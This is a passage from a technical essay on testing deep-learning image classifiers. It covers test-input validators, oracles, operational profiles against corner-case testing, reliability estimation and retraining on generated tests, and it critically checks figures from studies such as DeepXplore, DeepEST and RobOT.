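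Whether these validators agree with people is more important. Riccio and Tonella report 78% agreement on average and call it a good match, but the result is less favourable when their counts are added up across all generators and datasets.

| Validator | Valid for people, accepted | Valid for people, rejected | Invalid for people, accepted | Invalid for people, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dola's validator | 603 | 216 | 55 | 40 |
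| SelfOracle | 712 | 107 | 66 | 29 |

Dola's validator agreed with people on 70% of these 914 images, and SelfOracle agreed with them on 81%. A program that accepted every image would have agreed on 90%, because people judged 819 of them valid. The validators rejected mostly valid images and accepted most of the invalid ones.

The 42% is therefore probably much higher than the share of tests that people would reject. It also depends on which generative model is used to check validity. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's digits on three networks and under 1% on a fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. The people in the later study found every DLFuzz digit valid except one, on which they disagreed.

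### Do validators reject the corner cases?

A more basic objection is that these validators reject images for being unlike the training data, which is also what makes a rare input a corner case. If no training image contains a barred seven, the VAE may rebuild the bar badly. The validator would then reject the image, and the tester would never see any mistake the network makes on it.

This seems to happen in practice. DeepJanus turned house numbers into black-and-white outlines, and both validators rejected all 46 that people could read. On MNIST, SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people had found valid, largely because their backgrounds weren't completely black. These aren't natural corner cases, but they are readable images that differ from the training data.

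Moving the threshold wouldn't have solved this. SelfOracle accepted all 19 of the digit images that people found invalid and rejected 60 valid ones, so a looser threshold would still accept the 19 and a stricter one would still reject the 60. On ImageNet, the errors came instead from accepting invalid images. Its photographs are so varied that the VAEs could rebuild almost anything, including images that people saw as a meaningless patchwork.

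If a post office's network misreads a barred seven, the letter will go to the wrong address, even if the network was never trained on barred sevens. The argument that it's unfair to test a network on inputs unlike its training data may settle who is to blame for the error, but it doesn't prevent it. *Enhancing the Reliability of Intelligent Software Systems Through Novel Automated Testing Approaches*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, says that a network is only expected to generalise within the valid input distribution.

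Dola and colleagues have a better reply, proposing that the finished system include the validator in front of the network, so that it returns an error for unfamiliar inputs instead of passing them on. Testers could then test the network only on inputs that the validator accepts, and test the validator on a wider range. This seems right for sorting post, where a person can read the rejected envelopes. It helps less in a car, which has to respond to a white trailer even if the validator's training data included none. Testers would also still need corner cases to check the validator.

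Riccio and Tonella suggest improving validators by training them on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what the images mean. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) objects that many methods only flag outliers and ignore the rest of the distribution, and that generative models tend to filter out pixel-level changes.

Until such validators exist, it seems safer to inspect rejected images than to delete them. People could label 216 of the 256 images that Dola's validator rejected.

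### Newer validators

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents a validator that requests human help when its confidence is low. The researchers' partner, SmartInside AI, sells software that finds defects in power-grid equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to test its software for Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to them.

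Two trained labellers disagreed on about 13% of the resulting images. Of the rest, only 54.2% were valid. Some of the invalid images were so white that even an expert couldn't have found a defect, and others had snowflakes in places that made no sense.

The validator, HiL-TV, compares each new image with its original instead of with the whole training set:

1. It calculates 13 measures of similarity, such as shared texture and the difference in a network's internal representation.
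2. A simple classifier, trained on a small labelled part of the data, uses these measures to predict whether the change is acceptable.
3. HiL-TV accepts the predictions that are confident enough.
4. A person labels a few of the remaining images, the classifier learns from them, and the process repeats until no images are left.

On the power-grid images, this reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the data and 99% when they labelled 43%. A set of small photographs of cars and other objects was harder, and people had to label 82.1% of it to reach 99% accuracy. These are the best results from 720 combinations of settings per dataset, and some of the hardest power-grid images had already been removed because labellers disagreed about them, so a new user would probably get somewhat worse results.

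This approach partly answers the objection about corner cases. An image can be unlike anything in the training data and still be a faithful alteration of its original, and people decide the doubtful cases. But the approach needs an original to compare against, so it can't check a scene that a generator created from scratch.

Other researchers now use general-purpose AI models to do the checking. *SafeFix* (2025) uses two vision-language models to check whether each new image has the intended attributes and still fits its original label, and keeps only the images that pass. *XMutant* (2025) has ChatGPT label altered film reviews as "positive", "negative" or "invalid", five times each because its answers vary. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checks image quality first, then whether each image matches its intended design, and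 finally whether the categories look different from one another.

These models can check the label, which a VAE can't, but a similar objection can apply to them. *VTK-Bench* (2026) checks that generated questions are solvable by testing whether the model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct gives the expected answer when the picture, question and text agree. If a benchmark drops every item that such a model gets wrong, it may lose valid questions that are difficult for many models, which are the ones a tester most wants to keep.

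Developers therefore need to check the checker itself for errors. *VisionFoundry* (2026) audited an automatic verifier by hand and separated wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. In *DR-Arena* (2026), which generates tests for AI research agents, two experts examined 64 rounds of questions and answers and found that 90.6% of the questions followed the design and 89.1% of the marking guides were factually correct. A wrong guide can cause a correct answer to be reported as a failure.

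None of this establishes whether an image could occur in use, and sometimes the generator causes the errors. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, compared three sets of pictures illustrating the same 100 facts. Vision-language models scored more than 21 percentage points lower on pictures from an older Google image generator than on real photographs, but only 1.7 points lower on pictures from its successor. A tester who had used only the older generator would have blamed the models for most of that gap. Testers can detect this problem with little effort by also running the models on a small set of real photographs.

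### Three substitutes for a known label

A tester with a valid image still needs the correct answer to compare with the network's. Testers without a label can use a majority vote among networks, a metamorphic relation or a person's judgment, but these methods fail in different ways.

Suppose three networks each misread 10% of barred sevens. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together on only

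3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of them, so the vote would be more reliable than any one network. If the three networks always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time. If two of them read a barred seven as a 1 and the third reads it correctly, the vote blames the only network that got it right. With networks that learned from the same dataset, the vote is probably least reliable on inputs that are rare in that dataset.

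A metamorphic relation doesn't hold when the change alters the correct answer. Adding snow to a photograph shouldn't affect whether an insulator is cracked, but a diffusion model that adds the snow might also hide a crack or draw a new one. If the snow covers a crack, the test reports a failure when the network correctly finds no defect, and if the model draws a new crack, the test passes when the network misses it. The labellers in Ghobari's study didn't know enough about power equipment to rule out such changes, so the company's experts had to check every image the labellers had accepted.

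People can catch invalid inputs and wrong labels, but they are slow and don't always agree. After about three hours of training, Ghobari's labellers reached a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed about the validity of 24% to 32% of the house numbers, depending on the generator.

Leaving out such images, as both studies did, makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also removes many near-boundary inputs, since these tend to be the ambiguous ones. A tester could instead keep these images and record every person's answer. If six people out of ten see a 4 and four see a 9, either answer from the network is reasonable, but a 2 is clearly wrong.

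### From 1,000 reports to distinct faults

Suppose a tool reports 1,000 failures, 20% of the images are invalid, and 10% of the valid ones have changed their label. The number of real failures is

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 720

so 280 of the reports are false alarms. This happens to be close to the 72% that people confirmed for digits in Riccio and Tonella's study. For house numbers the same calculation would leave about 230.

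An automatic validator might not improve this much. SelfOracle rejected about 31% of the invalid images and 13% of the valid ones in that study. At those rates, it would remove 61 of the 200 invalid images and about 105 of the 800 valid ones. Roughly 834 reports would remain, and 626 of them would be real failures if label changes were as common among the rejected valid images as among the ones kept. The share of real failures would rise only from 72% to 75%, and the tester would lose 94 real failures.

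A tester who only wants to know what share of reports are real can have people check a random sample. If 72 of 100 are real, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 63% and 81%.

The 720 real failures also probably have fewer than 720 causes, but researchers often count them as if each had its own. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues), a survey of ways to reduce labelling, defines fault detection as finding as many wrongly predicted inputs as possible within a labelling budget. A developer repairing the network would rather know that 500 of the failures are low-contrast digits and 150 are fours with nearly closed tops.

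Clustering is one way to find such groups. A network converts each failing image into a list of numbers, and an algorithm puts images with similar lists together. A person then looks at a few images from each cluster and tries to name what they have in common. A few may be enough. Riccio and Tonella describe a study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people identifying the common cause of a group of failures did no worse with five images than with 10 to 15.

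Clustering the reports before anyone checks the labels can also save work. If the 1,000 reports fall into 40 clusters, a tester can check five images from each, or 200 in total. The tester can then discard a cluster of almost white images in one step, provided that the sample is typical of the rest.

However, the clusters depend on what the network represents, so they may not match anything a person can name, or may fail to separate known groups, as happened with the limb X-rays. The number of clusters also depends on the algorithm's settings, so "40 faults" is not a direct count like the 720 failures.

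The alternative is to describe each image by named attributes and look for combinations on which the model often fails. *SafeFix* calls such a combination a bug slice, and an example might be a truck in fog. DeepHyperion's maps similarly group digits by slant and thickness. These groups are easier to understand, but a tester can't use them to find a cause that nobody listed as an attribute.

A shared feature may also be a coincidence. If most of the failing trucks are red, the colour may be the cause, or the seeds may have included many red trucks. The tester can check by generating pairs of images that differ only in colour. If the network fails equally often on the blue versions, colour isn't the cause, and the tester has to look for something else that the failing images share.

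## How should rare cases be weighed against ordinary use?

A tester who has sorted the confirmed failures by cause still has to decide which ones are worth repairing. This depends partly on how often the failing inputs occur in use. Software engineers describe this with an operational profile, which gives the probability Op(x) that the next input is x. The failure rate is the total probability of the inputs that the system gets wrong:

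failure rate = Σ Op(x), summed over every x on which the system fails

This formula is the basis of the strongest objection to corner-case testing. Users only experience how a system behaves on the inputs they give it, and an input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the sum. Work on such inputs may therefore improve reliability very little.

In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the objection to neural networks. They argue that testers search for adversarial examples without considering the operational profile, and so are likely to waste their budget on examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose looking instead for "operational" adversarial examples, which have a relatively high chance of occurring.

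### Testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability

The objection predates deep learning. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two approaches to testing ordinary programs. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and waits for failures. In debug testing, the tester looks for inputs that seem likely to fail. The test generators described so far do debug testing, while testing on a representative held-out set is a form of operational testing.

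Frankl and colleagues judged each approach by the failure rate that remains after developers have repaired every problem the tests revealed. Suppose that problem i affects a share qᵢ of real inputs and that each test has a probability dᵢ of revealing it. After T tests, the expected failure rate is

Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ

In operational testing, dᵢ is equal to qᵢ. A debug tester tries to make it larger.

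If a digit network misreads barred sevens, and one digit in 10,000 is a barred seven, then testing it on 1,000 random digits has only a 9.5% chance of revealing the problem. Suppose a generator of unusual digits produces, on average, one barred seven per 100 images. Even if each generated image costs ten times as much to check, so that the same budget covers only 100 of them, the chance rises to 63%. For a single rare problem, debug testing is better whenever it raises each test's probability of detection by a larger factor than it raises the cost per test.

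When a system has several problems, testing may find the rare ones and miss the one that causes the most failures. Suppose a network has one problem that affects one digit in 1,000 and 50 others that each affect one in a million. Repairing the first would lower the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, 20 times as much as repairing all 50 others, which would lower it by 0.005. A generator that tends to find the 50 and miss the first will produce many failures, but repairing them will hardly improve the network. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

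They also worked out an example with one large problem that affects 1% of inputs and five small ones that affect 0.1% each. The target is a failure rate of at most 1%, so the tester has to find either the large problem or all five small ones. With only six tests available, the debug tester aims one at each problem, but the test aimed at the large one has only a 1% chance of revealing it.

| Method | Chance of finding any problem | Expected failure rate after repairs | Chance of meeting the target |
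|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 1.44% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, always finds each small problem | 100% | 0.99% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small problem | 99.8% | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small problem | 96.9% | 1.24% | 4.1% |

(The published table gives an expected rate of 0.10% in the second row. This appears to be a mistake, because the large problem remains in 99% of cases.)

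In the last row, the debug tester almost always finds a failure but is less likely to meet the target than the operational tester, who usually finds none. The example is contrived, and the debug tester still achieves a lower failure rate on average. But the example shows why the number of failures found, which most studies of test generators report, can be a poor measure of how much the tests helped.

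The better method can also change during testing. In another of their examples, debug testing quickly finds the most common problem, so after 400 tests its expected failure rate is 0.226%, compared with 0.250% for operational testing. Operational testing catches up after about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 its rate is 0.07%, compared with 0.19% for debug testing. This suggests using both methods, although testers can't tell when to switch without knowing which problems remain.

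For systems that must almost never fail, neither operational testing nor debug testing is enough. Operational tests are very unlikely to reveal the remaining problems, so debug testing offers the only real chance of finding them. But debug testing can't show how reliable the system has become, and by the rule of three, it would take an enormous number of operational tests to show that.

In the model, every repair removes the whole problem and creates no new ones. Frankl and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in many situations, even for ordinary programs. It is probably less realistic for a neural network, which has no faulty line of code to correct.

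### Two systems with different weaknesses

Frankl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their analysis also leaves out the consequences of failure, and that these can vary greatly from one bug to another. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose 0.1% of inputs are rare. System A fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 50% of rare ones, while System B fails on 0.2% of ordinary inputs and 1% of rare ones. The table gives the expected results for a million inputs, of which 1,000 are rare.

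| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary inputs | 999 | 1,998 |
| Failures on rare inputs | 500 | 10 |
| All failures | 1,499 (0.15%) | 2,008 (0.20%) |
| Total cost if every failure costs 1 | 1,499 | 2,008 |
| Total cost if a rare failure costs 100 | 50,999 | 2,998 |

A has the lower failure rate, so a developer who only wants to minimise the number of failures should choose it. But if a rare failure costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, B is about 17 times better. The general formula weights each failure by its cost c(x):

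expected cost = Σ Op(x) · c(x), summed over every x on which the system fails

B becomes the better choice once a rare failure is a little more than twice as bad as an ordinary one, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the factor of 100. B would also have the lower failure rate if rare inputs made up slightly more than 0.2% of the total instead of 0.1%. Developers who can't estimate the share of rare inputs to within a factor of two therefore can't be sure that A is more reliable.

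The objection to corner-case testing holds for inputs that are both rare and harmless. It's much weaker when a rare failure can kill someone, as with the white trailer, or when the developers don't know how rare the input is.

A company can reasonably weigh rare inputs differently for different products. *Exploring ML testing in practice* describes a team at Axis Communications that develops software to count people in places such as shopping malls. The counts only need to be accurate on average, so the team largely ignores corner cases. It can accept missing or double-counting someone in a funny hat if this doesn't noticeably affect the hourly or daily statistics. For security cameras, by contrast, a corner case such as an intruder crawling under the camera is critical.

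This describes one team's priorities, not a measured result, but simple arithmetic supports it. If one visitor in 1,000 wears a hat that causes a counting error, a shop with 5,000 visitors a day will miscount about five of them. A security camera might record one intruder a year, and if its software misses that person, it has failed at its main task.

Even the counting team calculates a separate F1 score for each kind of scene instead of relying on a single average, because conditions differ so much between sites. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are real people with the share of people the software detects.

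### Why a mixed test set doesn't give a failure rate

A test set that contains both ordinary and rare inputs is useful for finding problems, but its overall score is easy to misread. Suppose that a tester follows the advice to cover both kinds and makes half of the tests rare. System A will fail on about

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25%

of them, and B on 0.6%. A's real failure rate is 0.15%, so the test set exaggerates it by a factor of about 167. It also reverses the order of the two systems. Neither figure is wrong as a description of the test results, but neither predicts how often the system will fail in use.

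If the tester knows how likely each input was to enter the test set, importance weighting can correct this. Let Op(xᵢ) be the probability of test input xᵢ in use, T(xᵢ) its probability under the tester's selection method, and fᵢ a value that is 1 if the system fails on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. For n tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ [Op(xᵢ) / T(xᵢ)] · fᵢ

In the example, ordinary inputs make up 99.9% of real use but only 50% of the tests, so each ordinary failure gets a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Each rare failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With 1,000 tests, System A should fail on 250 of the 500 rare inputs and, on average, on half of one ordinary input. The estimate is then

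(0.5 × 1.998 + 250 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.15%

which is correct.

However, a real test set can't contain half a failure. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 ordinary inputs fails, in which case the estimate would be about 0.05%. One ordinary failure would raise it to about 0.25%. Weighting removes the systematic error, but 500 ordinary tests are still too few to measure the rate precisely.

It's better to use two test sets and combine their results. With 10,000 ordinary inputs and 500 rare ones, the standard error of A's overall failure rate would be about 0.03 percentage points, almost all of it from the ordinary inputs. The tester can also report the 50% failure rate on rare inputs separately, which readers couldn't see from a single weighted figure.

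Weighting can't correct for inputs that the tester had no chance of selecting, or for unrealistic ones, such as generated fog that is much denser than real fog.

### When the profile is unknown or people exploit it

Developers rarely know the full operational profile. Frankl and colleagues note that in many applications a profile covering every input is far too detailed to obtain, and that even a rough one takes considerable effort. For images, a full profile would have to assign a probability to every possible arrangement of pixels. The profile can also change, for example when a post office starts sorting letters from a country where people write sevens with a crossbar.

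A tester who knows only a plausible range for the share of rare inputs can calculate the failure rate at both ends. Suppose that this share is somewhere between 0.01% and 1%:

| Share of rare inputs | System A fails on | System B fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.60% | 0.21% |

B's failure rate hardly changes, while A's increases almost sixfold. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer B even if rare failures do no more harm than ordinary ones, because B's failure rate barely depends on the profile, which the developer has to guess. The difference is also a reason to test rare inputs, since a tester can't draw up such a table without measuring the failure rate on them.

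The profile is even less useful when someone wants the system to fail. An intruder may crawl because crawling people are harder to detect, so the camera's weakness makes the rare input more common. An attacker who finds one rare input that fools the system can also use it repeatedly.

Both A and B have such inputs, so neither is secure against a determined attacker. Someone who tried random rare inputs would need about two attempts on average to find a failure in A and about 100 in B. An attacker with access to the network's weights could find one far faster. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, random changes had practically no chance of altering the label, but one calculated step was enough. A tester who weighted that failure by its probability under random noise would give it almost no weight. For security, testers should ask how much effort it takes to find a failing input, since the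 failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to this.

### Looking for failures while estimating accuracy

The two aims don't always require separate tests. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method that selects likely failures from a large collection of unlabelled inputs from actual use, and people then label only those inputs. DeepEST can use the network's low confidence, an image's high surprise adequacy, or both combined as a sign that the network may be wrong.

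DeepEST picks the first image at random. For each later choice, it uses these signs with 80% probability and otherwise picks at random, so every remaining image has some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven selection, it divides each newly found failure by the probability of choosing that image. If an image was five times as likely to be chosen as it would be under random selection, a failure on it counts a fifth as much. This is importance weighting again, but DeepEST recalculates the selection probabilities after every test.

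Guerriero and colleagues compared DeepEST with random selection on five networks. They used the standard test sets in place of data from real use, chose 200 images at a time and repeated each experiment 30 times. In the table, precision is the inverse of the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate, so a value above 1 means DeepEST's estimate was better than random selection's.

| Network | True accuracy | Failures found, random selection | Failures found, confidence version | Failures found, combined version | Precision of combined version relative to random |
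|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.7 |

In the digit tests, the combined version found six to nine times as many failures as random selection and estimated accuracy much more precisely. On the other networks it found about twice as many failures, but its accuracy estimate was less precise for both VGG16 networks.

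On every network, the confidence version found the most failures but gave a less precise estimate than random selection. On VGG16 with CIFAR-10, its mean squared error was about seven times as large. There is still some trade-off between finding failures and estimating precisely. The summary by Guerriero and colleagues that DeepEST detects "from 5 to 30 times more mispredictions" is also too generous, because on two of the five networks even the best version found only two to three times as many as random selection.

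DeepEST also can't find mistakes on kinds of input that are missing from the collection.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the profile with tests of small changes. Their method extends the calculation for Systems A and B from two groups of inputs to thousands of small cells:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all the inputs in a cell should have the same label.
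2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input from use falls in cell i, based on how densely the existing data are packed there.
3. Test random inputs from the cell to estimate its failure rate λᵢ.
4. Add up Opᵢ · λᵢ over all the cells.

They used 62,500 cells for points in a square. Images have far too many dimensions to divide into cells this way, so for MNIST and CIFAR-10 they compressed the images with a variational autoencoder (VAE) and divided its latent space instead. They tested only the cells with the highest estimated use, measuring how often the network failed on slightly altered images.

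| Data | Error on held-out data | Average failure rate of the cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On MNIST, weighting by use reduced the failure rate by about two thirds. If the weights of the tested cells add up to about one, the network was less reliable where data were sparse, which is the assumption behind testing rare inputs. On CIFAR-10, the weighting made almost no difference. For the points in a square, it raised the failure rate because the boundary between the two labels ran through a densely populated area. The strength of the link between rarity and unreliability seems to depend on the task.

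The method's main weakness is how it treats rare inputs. Many cells contain no labelled data, and for these Zhao and colleagues take the network's most frequent answer as the correct label. If a network reads almost every barred seven as a 1, the method will record those answers as correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs another way to handle these cells, perhaps by having people label them.

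This may be why the method gives a failure rate of 0.5% for the points in a square, even though the network got 1.8% of the held-out points wrong. The published upper limit for that rate, also 0.5%, seems too low as well. The paper's formula and listed variances would put the limit at about 0.9%, unless those variances are really standard deviations.

Testing only the most heavily used cells creates a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of use and assuming the worst about the rest. But inputs that make up 0.1% of use could all lie in the untested 1%. Counting that 1% as failures would add one percentage point to the failure rate, which is five times System B's total. The estimate would be safe but too pessimistic to help choose between A and B.

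### What standards and laws require

Safety rules require more than average accuracy, but they don't settle how to weigh rare inputs. ISO 21448, the driving standard that Riccio and Tonella cite, divides scenarios into four groups according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A clear road by day is known and not hazardous. A white trailer against a bright sky is now a known hazard, but it may well have been an unknown one before the first such crash. Developers have to reduce both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

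Developers can use simulation to repeat known hazardous scenarios with many variations, and a search may uncover unknown hazards. But developers can't tell from a list of known hazards how much hazard remains unknown. Driving a representative sample of ordinary trips can provide an upper limit on how often unknown hazards occur, though it will probably miss the rarest.

The EU's AI Act is less specific. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must include the accuracy levels and metrics in the system's instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A separate paragraph on deliberate attacks requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

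Article 15 gives no numerical limits and doesn't mention corner cases or operational profiles. System A's provider could truthfully state an accuracy of 99.85%, and System B's provider 99.80%. A buyer who compared only these figures would choose A and might never learn that it fails on half of all rare inputs. The requirement for resilience could count against A, but the article doesn't explain how to measure resilience or weigh it against accuracy. It leaves the measurement methods largely to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say had received little attention.

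These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this, and the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

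## Does training on generated tests improve the model?

Once developers have decided which failures matter, they have to repair them. They usually do this by adding the failing inputs to the training data and training the network again:

1. Generate tests and keep those that the network gets wrong.
2. Discard invalid images and give the rest their correct labels.
3. Add them to the original training data.
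4. Train the network for a few more epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).
5. Measure the new network on ordinary data and on fresh generated tests. If the result isn't good enough, return to step 1.

Retraining can change every weight, so it may fix some failures, leave others and create new ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobOT* that revealing a bug is enough to justify a test of ordinary software, but a test of a neural network helps with repair only if retraining on it improves the network. They write that researchers had largely overlooked this step.

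### Early experiments

Pei and colleagues trained three small digit-recognition networks on the 60,000 MNIST training images, then added 100 images generated by DeepXplore and trained for five more epochs. They labeled the generated images by majority vote among networks. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly selected or adversarial images instead. DeepXplore's images improved average accuracy by 1% to 3% more than the alternatives did.

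This is a surprisingly large effect for images that made up less than 0.2% of the training data. Two of the networks already misread fewer than 2% of held-out digits, so neither could gain three percentage points on those digits. A gap that large could arise only if the comparison networks lost accuracy, or if the experiment used a different test set or starting point. In describing the experiment, Pei and colleagues don't specify which images they used to measure accuracy.

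They also used generated tests to find mislabelled training data. They relabelled 30% of the nines in MNIST as ones, trained a network on the result, and generated images that this network classified as a 1 but a network trained on the correct labels classified as a 9. They then searched for the training images most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. However, a developer with a suspect dataset usually has no correctly trained network for the comparison.

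Tian and colleagues retrained one of their driving networks, Epoch, on road images with artificial rain and fog. They used a random 66% of the altered images for training and tested the network on the other 34% and the unaltered versions of those images. They report an improvement of up to 46%, apparently in the mean squared error, which would reduce the typical steering error by about 27%. On the unaltered images, the mean squared error fell from 0.10 to 0.09, so the typical error fell from 7.9 degrees to 7.5.

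Retraining evidently did not worsen steering on ordinary images in this test, but the test was probably too easy. All the images came from one recording, so a random split can put nearly identical images in both the training and test data.

### Gains of 53.6% to 259.2%

Gao and Han (2019) report much larger gains in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*. They trained three networks to recognise German traffic signs, then used DeepXplore's method to cover parts of the signs with rectangles or dots. After retraining, accuracy rose by 259.2%, 53.6% and 58.3%.

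| Network | Ordinary test images, before | Covered signs, before | Covered signs, after | Gain in points | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 88.6% | 23.8% | 85.5% | 61.7 | 259.2% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.7% | 58.6% | 90.0% | 31.4 | 53.6% |
| LeNet-5 | 91.8% | 57.1% | 90.4% | 33.3 | 58.3% |

The reported gains are relative to each model's starting accuracy. LeNet-1 had the largest gain mainly because it started at 23.8%, and it was still the least accurate of the three models after training.

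A bigger problem is that Gao and Han measured accuracy on the same covered signs they had just added to the training data, so a network could have scored well by memorising them. The two comparison networks, trained on unchanged signs or on signs with random alterations, improved only slightly, but they had never seen the covered signs. The experiment shows that the networks could learn these images, but not that they could read a sign with a new sticker on it.

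The seeds also came from the ordinary test set, so any later score on that set would include signs that the network had already been trained on in altered form, with the right labels. Gao and Han noticed that the majority vote was sometimes wrong, so they used each seed's original label instead.

### Fresh tests from the same generator

Vekariya and colleagues made an obvious improvement by keeping some of their fuzzer-generated images out of training. Accuracy on these held-out images rose by 77.5 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the original test set fell by only 0.37 points on average and 2.35 at most.

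Both figures probably make the repair look better than it was. The fuzzers kept only images that the old network misclassified, so its accuracy on them was presumably close to zero, and almost any change to the network would have raised it. The held-out images also had the same kinds of fog, blur and lighting as the training images. On CIFAR-100, with about 125 failures per photograph, many held-out images would also show the same objects as training images, unless the researchers kept all versions of a photograph on one side of the split. As in Gao and Han's study, the seeds came from the ordinary test set, so the loss on ordinary images may be larger than 0.37 points.

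*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) similarly evaluated retraining by testing the models on a random 10% of each generated set. Accuracy still fell in some cases, so even this fairly easy test can reveal a failed repair.

Images from a generator that wasn't used in retraining are a harder test for a retrained network. Wang and colleagues retrained networks on images from two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps. The networks' accuracy was 19 to 26 points lower on average on images from three testing tools than on images from the two attacks. The table shows accuracy on the tools' images, averaged over three ways of choosing the training images.

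| Dataset | DeepXplore's images | DLFuzz's images | ADAPT's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.1% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 44.6% | 33.6% | 43.3% |
| SVHN | 34.6% | 31.0% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 13.9% | 17.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a developer who tested only with the original attacks would have badly overestimated the repair.

### Which tests are worth training on?

RobOT, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, chooses tests by their expected value for retraining. For an image x, it estimates how much further the network's cost could rise within a permitted distance ε:

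FOL(x) = ε · ‖∇f(x)‖₂

The last term is the length of the gradient. A value near zero suggests the image is already close to the worst case in its neighbourhood. RobOT collects images with very low and very high values, so the network learns from both strong and weak attacks.

Given 20 minutes per dataset, RobOT produced an average of 13,667 failing images, and retraining on them raised accuracy under attack by 51 points. ADAPT, which tries to increase neuron coverage, produced more failing images (17,864), but retraining on them raised accuracy by only 34 points. In a separate experiment with images from the two attacks, retraining lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.07 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 on SVHN.

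*White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents SUNTest, a newer tool that identifies neurons whose activity is associated with mistakes on the training data, then alters images to activate those neurons and produce varied errors. The researchers tested it on eight networks, with 200 seeds for each. They retrained the networks for five epochs on the original and generated images together, and repeated this five times.

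The SUNTest evaluation avoids some of the problems above. It left out the test images used as seeds and mixed the remaining ones with adversarial versions made by standard attacks, so it did not rely on SUNTest's own images. Averaged over five mixtures, accuracy rose by 7.4 to 22.0 points, depending on the network. SUNTest gave the largest average gain on six networks, but DLFuzz did better on the two digit-recognition networks.

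However, the result depends on the mix of adversarial and ordinary images. For two networks, SUNTest did best when every image was adversarial and worst when most were ordinary. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Network | Adversarial share | DLFuzz | ADAPT | RobOT | SUNTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 20% | 4.48 | 3.67 | 4.38 | 1.66 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 18.60 | 17.42 | 18.95 | 22.03 |
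| ConvNet, SVHN | 20% | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| ConvNet, SVHN | 100% | 12.28 | 13.55 | 8.58 | 20.03 |

No mixture consisted only of ordinary images, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If g is the gain on ordinary images, the first and second rows imply

0.8 · g + 0.2 · 22.03 = 1.66

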